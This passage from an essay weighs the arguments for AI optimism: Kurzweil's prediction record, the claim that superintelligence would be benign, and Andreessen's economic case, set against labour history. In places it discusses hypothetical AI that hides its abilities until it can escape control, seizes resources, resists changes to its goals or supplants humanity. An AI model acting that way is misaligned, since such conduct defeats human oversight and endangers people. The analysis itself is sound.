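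One of Kurzweil's forecasts does test the link between technology and better lives. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, so people would gain remaining years faster than they used them up. Kurzweil, born in 1948, stood to benefit, although forecasters in general don't seem to choose dates to suit their own lifespans. Life expectancy had actually been rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and part of the worldwide rise came from fewer early deaths in poorer countries. The acceleration he predicted didn't happen. Computing kept getting cheaper, but lifespans also depend on biology, medical care and the way people live.

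People may also decline to use a technology that works. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and meetings would be remote by 2019. The tools existed by then, but people generally preferred to meet in person until the 2020 pandemic left them little choice.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil made many predictions for specific years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so they can be checked. He counted 108 for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these make 102, or 94%. In another count that he commissioned, 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, were judged correct.

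In 2010, John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, examined some of these claims in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he later insisted that many if not most chips were three-dimensional. According to a 2008 market survey, they would reach only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest of the chip market, by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted displays built into glasses, and he counted this as correct because a few existed and he hadn't said they would be common. Predictions read this way are very hard to get wrong and of little use to anyone deciding what to build or buy.

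Armstrong and colleagues looked for more independent judges. They split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 ratings. A second group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, rated the predictions under looser conditions. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 in the same way, making 3,078 ratings.

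| Share of ratings | 2009, nine volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | about 24% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 13% | about 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | about 67% |

About 12% of the ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were "true", 12% were "weakly true" and 52% were "false". The volunteer raters agreed unanimously on five predictions, all of which they rated "false". Many of the worst failures concerned virtual reality.

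These are percentages of ratings rather than of predictions. One of the nine volunteers for 2009 supplied almost a third of the ratings, though giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. The 2019 results depend more on the method. Averaging the ratings for each statement leaves only three of the 105 clearly true and only 32 clearly false. Many of the rest fall in between because the volunteers disagreed, sometimes over what Kurzweil had meant.

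The statements weren't equally hard or independent of one another, either. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A participant who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reported the 2009 results, had marked the first prediction false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay as they were. The volunteers also came largely from one online community with an interest in AI, and nobody had a comparable list from other forecasters of 1999 to show what a good score would be.

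Armstrong and colleagues still found 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. That seems fair for a ten-year forecast, though without a baseline it is hard to say how impressive. But no reasonable adjustment would raise 42% to Kurzweil's own figure of 94%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that he makes poor use of feedback, and that his model of continuing growth in computing deserves more attention than his personal judgement.

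Some of Kurzweil's successes were real. In 1990, he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2001, he wrote that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Developers now train language models on enormous collections of text, so his guess was good, though slightly early.

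Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, also looks much more plausible than it once did. In 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers who considered it highly unrealistic. Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by then. The date is now within the range of serious forecasts, although some experts still expect to wait decades longer. Kurzweil deserves credit for sticking to a date that many experts dismissed. He expected to get there by reverse engineering the brain, which isn't how developers built today's leading systems, but someone who extrapolates a trend can be right about the date even if they are wrong about the method.

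### How other futurists did

In 2022, a software engineer who had worked at Google compared Kurzweil's record with those of other futurists listed on Wikipedia. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too far ahead to score properly.

The engineer then looked at people with better records. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing, and scored about 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Microsoft executives of the 1990s gave few dates, but in internal memos they foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system.

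The scores make this comparison look fairer than it is. One person did the grading and counted near misses as misses, so Kurzweil's 7% isn't comparable with the volunteers' 42%. The engineer picked the successful forecasters from memory, which favours people whose predictions had come true. Caplan mostly bet against other people's extreme claims, which wins bets but would rarely predict a great change before it was obvious. Yegge and the Microsoft executives were predicting less far ahead than Kurzweil often did, and could see what was happening inside large technology companies.

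The engineer's explanation of why the forecasts failed is more useful than the scores. The better forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought the engineer had marked him too generously. The worse ones applied one or two big ideas to everything, were sure that growth would continue, and rounded the facts in their favour. Kurzweil, for example, described a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 years in life expectancy as almost half a year. Well-known pessimists seemed to do no better, for similar reasons.

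Several of the futurists also saw only the benefits of a technology. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that online shopping would soon take place in immersive virtual reality, without the frustrations of menus and forms. He assumed that companies would use better technology to give customers a better experience. They could instead use it to provide the same service at lower cost, or a worse service at a still lower cost.

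Dixon made a similar leap from a trend he had predicted roughly correctly. In 1998, he expected phone lines to keep getting cheaper and concluded that people would have a huge number of them at home by 2005.

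## The claim that a superintelligence would be good because it is intelligent

Kurzweil trusts future machines largely because he expects them to descend from human minds. Other optimists think that ancestry doesn't matter, because any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. If so, nobody has to make AI safe. A superintelligence would be benign without control, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. The argument has three premises:

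1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Any mind that knows these truths will act on them.

The first premise is moral realism. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the second moral cognitivism and the third moral internalism. Philosophers more often use "cognitivism" for the narrower view that moral statements can be true or false. Häggström calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute each of them.

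Moral realism alone doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be good. Even if it is a fact that torturing people for fun is wrong, a machine might be unable to detect that fact, or might know it and not care.

### Reason and motive

Philosophers have long disputed the third premise. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Immanuel Kant held that a more rational being would see more clearly what is moral and have a stronger motive to do it. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then machines that became vastly more intelligent would also become vastly more moral. But the second condition is doubtful, because Kant's kind of rationality may include a moral sense, and a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without one.

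A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog mostly agrees with Hume. It argues that superintelligence might grow out of programs for making paperclips, fighting wars, trading stocks or comforting lonely people, and that it would be odd if such different systems all ended up with the same goals. The post adds that even if Kant was right, his view covers only rational agents with conscious goals and values, and a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being such an agent.

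### The Superwisdom Thesis

*The Superwisdom Thesis* (2025), which the inventor Max Abecassis wrote with the AI model Claude, asserts all three premises. Abecassis posted it on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI safety, and some of them dismissed it for ignoring decades of earlier work. It is still a useful example because it claims without hedging that superintelligence "will necessarily develop beneficial alignment".

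Abecassis argues that a system that redesigns itself must be able to tell better designs from worse ones. He thinks this ability can't be confined to engineering, so a mind that sees the efficiency of a honeycomb will also see what is valuable in living things and in moral conduct. In his view, it will then examine its own goals, find the arbitrary or destructive ones incoherent, and drop them. His examples of objective value include the sphere, which encloses the most volume for its surface area. He says a mind that recognized such elegance while remaining inelegant itself would face a contradiction and would have to improve.

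But a sphere is the best shape only for someone who wants to enclose a lot of space with little surface. Lungs need a large surface in a small space, so a sphere would be a bad design for them. An engineer can learn from geometry which shape suits a purpose, but not which purpose to have. In the same way, a machine could judge every change to its own code by whether it led to more paperclips without contradicting itself. A LessWrong reader of the thesis objected similarly that an elegant equation is useful to almost any intelligent agent because it describes something complicated simply, but that this doesn't make elegance worth pursuing for its own sake.

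Abecassis also weakens his claim of inevitability. He thinks that trying to control a superintelligence could make it hide its abilities until it was strong enough to escape. In *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* (2025), he warns that systems with superhuman power but human aims could do great harm before "superwisdom" arrives, and he urges developers to speed through this period. Both warnings imply that the outcome depends on what people do now. *Superwisdom Must Emerge Before Superhuman AI*, a post that uses the same vocabulary, states the condition in its title.

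### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply to the whole argument is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

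The thesis fits with Hume's view, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an intelligent machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might never acquire them. It might even work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom even grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that everyone who fully understands them is moved by them. A machine could still plan brilliantly without whatever faculty full understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, yet the man could be very clever at scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom can therefore accept the first premise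 and even a version of the third, but he denies that intelligence, in his sense, guarantees the moral understanding the argument needs.

A machine would also have a reason to keep the goal it started with. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by its present standard, the number of paperclips, and since it would make fewer after the change, it would normally refuse. Häggström imagines an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine gives up its goal, and offers a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine would accept only because the deal brings it more paperclips, not because it had learned that ecosystems matter more.

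*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people overstate the orthogonality thesis when they go from claiming that a hostile AI is possible to claiming that one is likely. This is fair, because knowing that a mind could want anything tells us little about which minds developers will build. But Abecassis says that a superintelligence with arbitrary goals is impossible, and a single possible example is enough to refute that. To show that AI might really turn out badly, a critic also needs evidence that people might build such a mind. How likely they are to build one depends on how developers train their systems and what precautions they take.

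### Could a general intelligence fail to question its goals?

The best reply to Bostrom concerns the meaning of "intelligence". The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) say they think both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal.

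Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It is instructed to play as well as possible, and it decides to seize the world's energy supplies or kill everyone in order to do so. Actual chess programs are no threat, however well they play, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, the computer would have to consider its situation outside the game. If it can work out that it can't win when someone has switched it off, they ask, why couldn't it also work out that some things matter more than winning?

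They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But this comparison partly undermines their argument, because a general can give up battles without ever asking whether the war is worth winning. A machine could likewise be flexible about its methods while keeping its final goal fixed.

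Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about anything people can think about, including whether promises matter. But it could consider a claim without accepting it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", it is false that keeping promises is better than breaking them when this has no effect on the game, and a superintelligent Go player would recognize that. If "better" means something else, such as less suffering, the machine could agree that keeping promises is better and still see no reason to care.

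The argument therefore depends on whether there are moral truths that motivate everyone who knows them. Häggström doubts that such truths exist, but admits that his defence of the orthogonality thesis is somewhat circular. He argues that the paperclip machine would keep its goal because that is what having a final goal means, but if the Tall Order is true, a superintelligent mind can't have a stable final goal of that kind.

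The main evidence for this claim is that humans question their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Häggström suggests that we do this because we don't clearly know what our final goals are. Our intelligence could also be the reason, but we have only one highly intelligent species to judge from, and its record with less intelligent creatures isn't encouraging. *Quick pig-based intuition pump on superintelligence* describes how a court in Burgundy tried a herd of pigs in 1379 for trampling a child and had three of them executed, and notes that people now gas pigs on an industrial scale. A believer in moral convergence can reply that humans aren't yet intelligent enough, and that moral arguments have persuaded some people to stop eating meat. But that reply is compatible with almost any amount of cruelty, so it is hard to test.

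Müller and Cannon warn that very capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage, and they say the risk of extinction deserves study because they may have made a mistake. They don't claim that a superintelligence would be good. If they are right, one argument for disaster fails, but an optimist would still need an argument that a machine able to reflect on its goals would arrive at good ones.

Partial convergence is also possible. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing a mind that repeatedly revises its goals until they settle. They could settle on almost anything if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one set of goals if the Tall Order is. There might instead be a handful of possible final sets, some much better for us than others. Designers would then have less control than Bostrom supposes, but they would still need to start the machine with goals close to a good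 final set.

Some moral realists also think that designers need to help make a superintelligence good. *Notes on Superwisdom & Moral RSI*, which bases its hopes for alignment on moral realism, treats intelligence as only part of what moral convergence requires. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, argues that developers should build AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, which would be unnecessary advice if every superintelligence were bound to do this anyway.

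### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky now predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone, but in the late 1990s he expected it to be moral. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he recalls thinking that a superintelligence could reason about right and wrong and was "bound to come up with the right answer". He was so unsure of his own moral views that he didn't entirely rule out that killing people might be right, and he left such questions for the superintelligence to answer.

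He also argued that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do whether or not moral truths existed. If they did, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and if they didn't, a world in which AI killed everyone would be no worse than the present one.

This argument misses the case that matters most, though it seems to cover every case. Our lives might have value while the superintelligence either failed to see it or saw it and didn't care, and people would then have everything to lose. Yudkowsky considered whether the first premise was true but took the other two for granted.

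Yudkowsky later wrote a series of posts about how he had held on to the belief that a superintelligence would be good because it is intelligent. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) dates the events to roughly 2000 to 2003, and *Rationality Reading Group* summarizes the posts. He was good at defeating other people's ideas and took this as a sign that his own were correct, but someone can win every argument against weak opponents and still be wrong. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he says his more embarrassing error was to take a "mysterious view of morality". This view let him expect a machine to solve morality without asking himself what a solution would look like.

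Yudkowsky began to doubt his position when he noticed a small inconsistency, but he didn't give it up at once. He first considered "Friendly AI", meaning AI that people deliberately design to be benevolent, as a backup plan. This let him explore the alternative without admitting that he was wrong. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he published in 2001, already described the design features that a benevolent AI would need, but he dates his final change of mind to 2003.

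Yudkowsky had avoided the question of how a superintelligence would find out what is right. If programmers build an AI that builds a better AI, and so on, something in the first one has to make the later ones search for morality instead of, say, better chess moves. He couldn't write down a procedure for discovering morality, or a procedure for finding that procedure, and had been counting on one to emerge at some point in the process.

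Defenders of moral convergence reply that evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring, yet gave us a general ability to reason, which moral realists think we have used to find some moral truths. A machine trained for another purpose might do the same. This is a reasonable argument for the second premise but a weaker one for the third. Humans started out with sympathy, shame and loyalty, so they already cared about much of what morality concerns. An artificial mind might have none of these feelings.

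Yudkowsky's retraction doesn't refute his old view. People sometimes give up true beliefs for bad reasons, and having been confidently wrong once doesn't make his present forecast more reliable. He also wrote the account of his motives years later, after he had come to see his earlier self as foolish. The account is still a plausible example of how a clever person protects a hopeful belief. His objection about the missing procedure tells us more about whether a superintelligence would be good than his change of mind does.

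### When the "good" outcome leaves people out

Even if all three premises are true, the result might horrify most people, because the moral truth might not favour humans. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Häggström recounts, Bostrom considers what would happen if pleasure were the only thing of value. A superintelligence that acted on this truth would convert as much matter as it could, including our bodies, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and hedonium would fill nearly all the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction, possibly without harm to anyone, would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

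An optimist who means "good for people" therefore needs a fourth premise, that it is morally better to preserve humanity. Abecassis supplies one, since he thinks a superintelligence would value close-knit communities in which several generations live together. But he expects "selective preservation" of human populations in conditions that suit these communities, and recommends maintaining small-scale farming life. Selective preservation might not include everyone now alive, and people who like living in cities might not consider it a good outcome.

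Other writers call the outcome good without promising that AI will serve people. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that AI will succeed humanity and that we should welcome this. His factual argument has four steps: there is no authority that speaks for all of humanity and could impose a different course; researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works; they won't stop at human-level intelligence; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concludes that either AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over.

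The first and last steps are the most doubtful. Societies can hold back from developing a technology without a world government forcing them to, as they have with human cloning. Among humans, the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, because power also depends on wealth, law and other people's loyalty. A much wider gap in intelligence might outweigh these factors, but that is a prediction about an unprecedented situation.

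Sutton thinks we should see intelligent machines as our offspring and be proud of them. This value judgement doesn't follow from the claim that they will replace us. Everyone will die, but few people think that makes death good. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that whether to celebrate such machines or be horrified by them seemed to him a matter of choice.

There is a serious case for celebrating if machines succeed us. If love, curiosity and understanding make human life valuable, it is hard to see why they should matter only in minds made of neurons. Parents usually hope that their children will surpass them, and few people mind that their distant descendants may be very unlike them. But this argument assumes that the machines would be conscious. If they weren't, they might do impressive work without anyone there to enjoy it. The argument is also much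 stronger for a gradual handover that people agree to than for a violent one, since wanting your children to surpass you doesn't mean accepting being killed by them.

Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, draw a similar conclusion from physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, helped start this online movement in 2022. Its founders cite research by the physicist Jeremy England, who argued that matter driven by an outside source of energy can, under some conditions, organize itself to absorb and dissipate more energy. They extend this idea to life, markets and civilization. They believe that the universe tends towards more intelligence and energy use and that we should help it along, and they say they have no special loyalty to biological life.

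As a factual claim, this goes far beyond England's work, which doesn't show that civilizations must keep growing. Mars has absorbed sunlight for more than four billion years and, as far as anyone knows, has never produced a civilization. The second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases, would hold whether AI prospered, people did, or both died out, so it gives no reason to expect one of these futures over another.

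The value claim is open to an objection that the biologist T. H. Huxley made in 1893 against people who drew moral lessons from evolution. He argued that ethical progress means combating the cosmic process, not imitating it. A tendency in nature can be strong and still be bad for us. A forest fire releases energy much faster than the living forest did, but that doesn't make the fire an improvement. If "good" just means using more energy, it is easy to predict that AI will bring a good future, but that prediction is no reassurance about what will happen to people.

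Effective accelerationists have a better argument when they treat energy as a means. Almost everything people value takes energy, and many competing inventors often find solutions that a central authority would miss. Strict controls on AI could also leave a few governments and companies with too much power. These are sensible reasons for wanting faster progress, but they concern what technology does for people, and the evidence for them has to come from economic history rather than thermodynamics.

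## Marc Andreessen: machines have always made people richer

Marc Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI. He made the best-known economic case for optimism about AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that intelligence improves almost every part of human life, that AI will give us far more of it, and that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. He concludes that AI can make "everything we care about better". He expects a tireless tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, higher wages worldwide, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will get better advice.

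Andreessen says these gains will come "if we let it", by which he mostly means if governments leave companies alone. If they do, he expresses almost no doubt about the outcome. He writes, for example, that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

He does accept that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he thinks the greatest risk is that China wins the race to develop it. He wants governments to enforce existing laws, use AI for defence, and help American companies win. Governments could choose not to do these things, so even on his account a good outcome isn't inevitable.

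### Who benefits from intelligence?

Andreessen's evidence for his first premise is that smarter people tend to do better at school and work, earn more, live longer and feel more satisfied with their lives. These benefits go mainly to the smart people themselves. If a landlord and a tenant both hire cleverer lawyers, one of them still loses the case. Good advice could help two governments avoid a war that neither wants, but it could also help a ruler conquer his neighbour more efficiently. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs raises this objection in his notes on Andreessen's essay.

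Andreessen also claims that intelligence has raised our standard of living about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. Living standards have risen, but the number can't refer to income, because one ten-thousandth of an average American's income is less than $10 a year, and nobody could have lived on that.

Even a correct figure would only be an average over all technologies. *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, an article in the politics and policy newsletter Slow Boring, describes the mistake of going from the true claim that technology has been enormously good on net to the conclusion that every technology is good. Leaded petrol made engines run better but also poisoned children for decades.

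Andreessen admits that many technologies have had bad results, but he still treats fear of AI as another moral panic, like earlier ones over electric lighting and radio. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects such panics. Jacobs asks where the archive includes people whose warnings came true. It's a good question, because we can't estimate how often warnings are wrong from a collection of only the wrong ones.

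### The "category error"

Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it mistakes AI for a different kind of thing. Animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to. AI is mathematics and code, he says, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

A week later, Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, replied in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He called it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build. The engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant, for example, didn't want it to melt down. A reactor isn't alive, so we can't conclude that people can control AI just because AI isn't alive either.

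*The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument...* (Hays, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also objected to the "just math" argument. Amodei didn't think AI posed an immediate danger to humanity, but he thought that being "just math" was a bad reason to dismiss the risk. The software that guides a missile is also just math, and its danger depends on what the missile does.

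Patel's reply shows only that Andreessen's argument can't rule out AI escaping control, not that it will happen. The argument also fits badly with the rest of the essay, which expects AI to advise generals and presidents. The more useful AI becomes in that role, the more depends on its behaving as intended, and a toaster has no comparable responsibility. Developers have since reported AI agents acting outside their instructions.

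Andreessen asks what evidence would falsify the belief that AI might kill everyone. People who hold that belief should answer him, but he should also say what evidence would falsify his own claim that technology will never destroy jobs.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Dial of Progress*, found the essay's arguments so weak that he looked for another explanation of its certainty. He suggests that Andreessen thinks public debate can only speed up or slow down progress as a whole, with no room for nuance. People who believe that will praise all progress, because they expect that admitting one danger would slow everything else. This is a guess about motives, and Andreessen may believe what he wrote. If Mowshowitz is right, though, the essay's certainty is meant to promote progress and is weak evidence that AI will turn out well.

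### From productivity to wages

Andreessen's economic argument is much stronger. He says people who fear mass unemployment commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. When machines let a company make more with less, competition pushes its prices down. Customers spend what they save on other things, and the companies that supply those things hire more workers. Wages also rise, because a worker with better tools produces more, and an employer who won't pay for the extra output may lose the worker to one who will.

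David George restated this argument for Andreessen Horowitz in May 2026, in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. Roughly a third of American workers had farm jobs in the early twentieth century, and about 2% did by 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the former farm workers didn't stay unemployed. After spreadsheets arrived, the country lost about a million bookkeepers but gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. George also appeals to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

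Whether an industry gains or loses jobs depends on how much more people buy when its prices fall. Suppose that output per worker rises by a factor of A and prices fall in proportion. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, then sales grow by a factor of A^ε, and the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

If output per worker doubles, employment in the industry rises by about 41% when ε is 1.5 and falls by about 29% when ε is 0.5. Food is an example of the second case, because people don't eat twice as much when groceries cost half as much. George concedes in a footnote that the same is true of phones and cars once a household has enough of them, but he thinks we are far from the limit of our demand for thinking.

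Farm workers therefore needed other industries to grow. Exposing the lump-of-labour fallacy shows that such growth is possible, so machines don't have to cause unemployment, but it doesn't show that the new jobs will come quickly, pay as well, or go to people rather than machines.

Higher productivity also doesn't necessarily raise wages. Andreessen says pay depends on a worker's marginal productivity, which is how much one more worker would add to output. This can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose 100 warehouse workers pack 10,000 boxes a day. The owner installs robots, and 20 people now oversee the packing of 20,000 boxes a day. Output per worker has risen from 100 boxes to 1,000. But if the robots do nearly all the packing, a twenty-first worker might add only 50 boxes, and the owner has no reason to offer higher pay.

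### Britain, 1780 to 1900

The Industrial Revolution is the obvious test of Andreessen's claim, since he dates the fear of job losses to the arrival of the mechanical loom. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared British output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living).

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
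| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose by about 177% and real wages by about 150%, which supports Andreessen. But before 1840 real wages grew by only about 0.2% a year, so a worker could work a whole career in the world's most inventive economy and hardly notice their pay improving. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s.

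Some people also did far worse than the average. Hand-loom weavers earned good money when spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but their earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

These figures are uncertain because historians disagree about how much prices rose. If money wages rise by 50%, real wages rise by 15% when prices rise by 30%, but by 36% when prices rise by only 10%. Charles Feinstein concluded in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark used different data on prices and wages in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (2005) and found faster growth. Allen compared their methods and reached a conclusion closer to Feinstein's. If Clark is right, the pause was shorter and less severe, but there was probably still a long delay between the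 first factories and large wage gains.

Machines may not have caused the delay, either. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, tariffs kept grain expensive, and the population of England roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. An optimist can fairly argue that without the new industries, so many extra workers would have driven wages down. Allen agrees that technical progress drove the growth, but he thinks it caused the inequality too. New machines raised profits by increasing the demand for capital. Wages caught up only after factory owners had reinvested those profits for decades.

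In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers shared in the later gains partly because they had won the vote and formed unions, and because new technologies created new tasks for them. On that view, wages might not have risen if people had acted differently. Allen's explanation relies less on politics, but it still requires owners to keep investing in ways that make labour valuable.

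### The telephone operators

National averages don't show what happened to the people whom machines replaced. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross followed some of them in *Answering the Call of Automation*, a study of American telephone operators. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the country's telephone network, and most of the operators' jobs in the affected cities disappeared.

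AT&T converted different cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had just switched with cities that hadn't. Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have jobs as those in other cities. As Andreessen would predict, growth in secretarial, restaurant and other work made up for the lost switchboard jobs.

Feigenbaum and Gross also linked individual women's census records across decades to see what happened to those who were already operators. Although the labour market recovered, ten years later these women were more likely than comparable operators elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations.

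George's example of travel agents lacks this kind of evidence. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as they did in 2000, and George says the others found work elsewhere. His evidence is that about the same share of Americans have jobs as in 2000, after adjusting for age. But that share would look the same if former agents had retired early and younger people had filled new jobs. He also points out that average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. The remaining agents may have become more productive, but the average would also rise if the agencies had cut their lowest-paid staff, even if nobody got a raise.

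Predicting that people will be better off in the end is therefore different from predicting that the people living through the change will be better off. In both Britain and the switchboard cities, the first prediction was more accurate than the second. A 50-year-old translator deciding whether to retrain needs the second, as does a government deciding how much unemployment insurance to provide over the next ten years.

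George's essay allows for this difference more than its title suggests. He calls permanent unemployment across the whole economy a fantasy, but he expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining. Millions of people could lose good jobs and never find equally good ones without contradicting his forecast, as long as the total number of jobs held up.

The consequences of being wrong also differ. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, points out that if governments believe the optimists and the optimists are wrong, displaced workers will depend on a safety net that wasn't designed for so many people. If governments prepare and the jobs survive, they will have spent some money on insurance they didn't need.

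### Jobs in 2026

By 2026, AI had caused little visible change in total US employment. Lichtenberg lists the main studies George relies on. In surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. The Yale Budget Lab described the labour market in April as largely stable.

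Young workers are the main exception. Stanford's "Canaries" study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16%, relative to other workers, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, put the gap at 19%. The gap is a difference relative to other workers, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, for instance, a 19% gap would mean an actual fall of about 11%.

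George cites other data that point the opposite way. Unemployment among young software engineers had returned to its usual trend by May. College graduates were finding jobs more easily and people without degrees less easily, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were eliminating entry-level office work.

Both findings could be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and goes into sales is missing from the count of programmers in one set of figures but counted as employed in the other. That would resemble the experience of the young women who came of age after their city's telephone exchange had switched. The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of interest rates, which rose sharply the year ChatGPT came out and led many technology companies to stop hiring.

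Some of George's more hopeful evidence is weak. He reports that executives on earnings calls talk about AI helping workers about eight times as often as they talk about AI replacing them, but few executives want to announce replacements in public. He says job openings for software developers have been rising since early 2025, but admits it is too soon to know whether AI is the reason. He may be right that building data centres has made AI a net creator of jobs so far, but those jobs come from building AI and are little evidence of what will happen when companies use it.

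Overall, these data count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2026. They are much weaker evidence about 2036, because most of the effects they measure come from AI that could do only parts of people's jobs. In an interview summarized in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen said that both AI's utopians and its doomers expect change too soon, because a world of eight billion people is messy. Slower change would give workers more time to adapt, but it would also delay the boom he promised in 2023.

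### If machines can do the new jobs too

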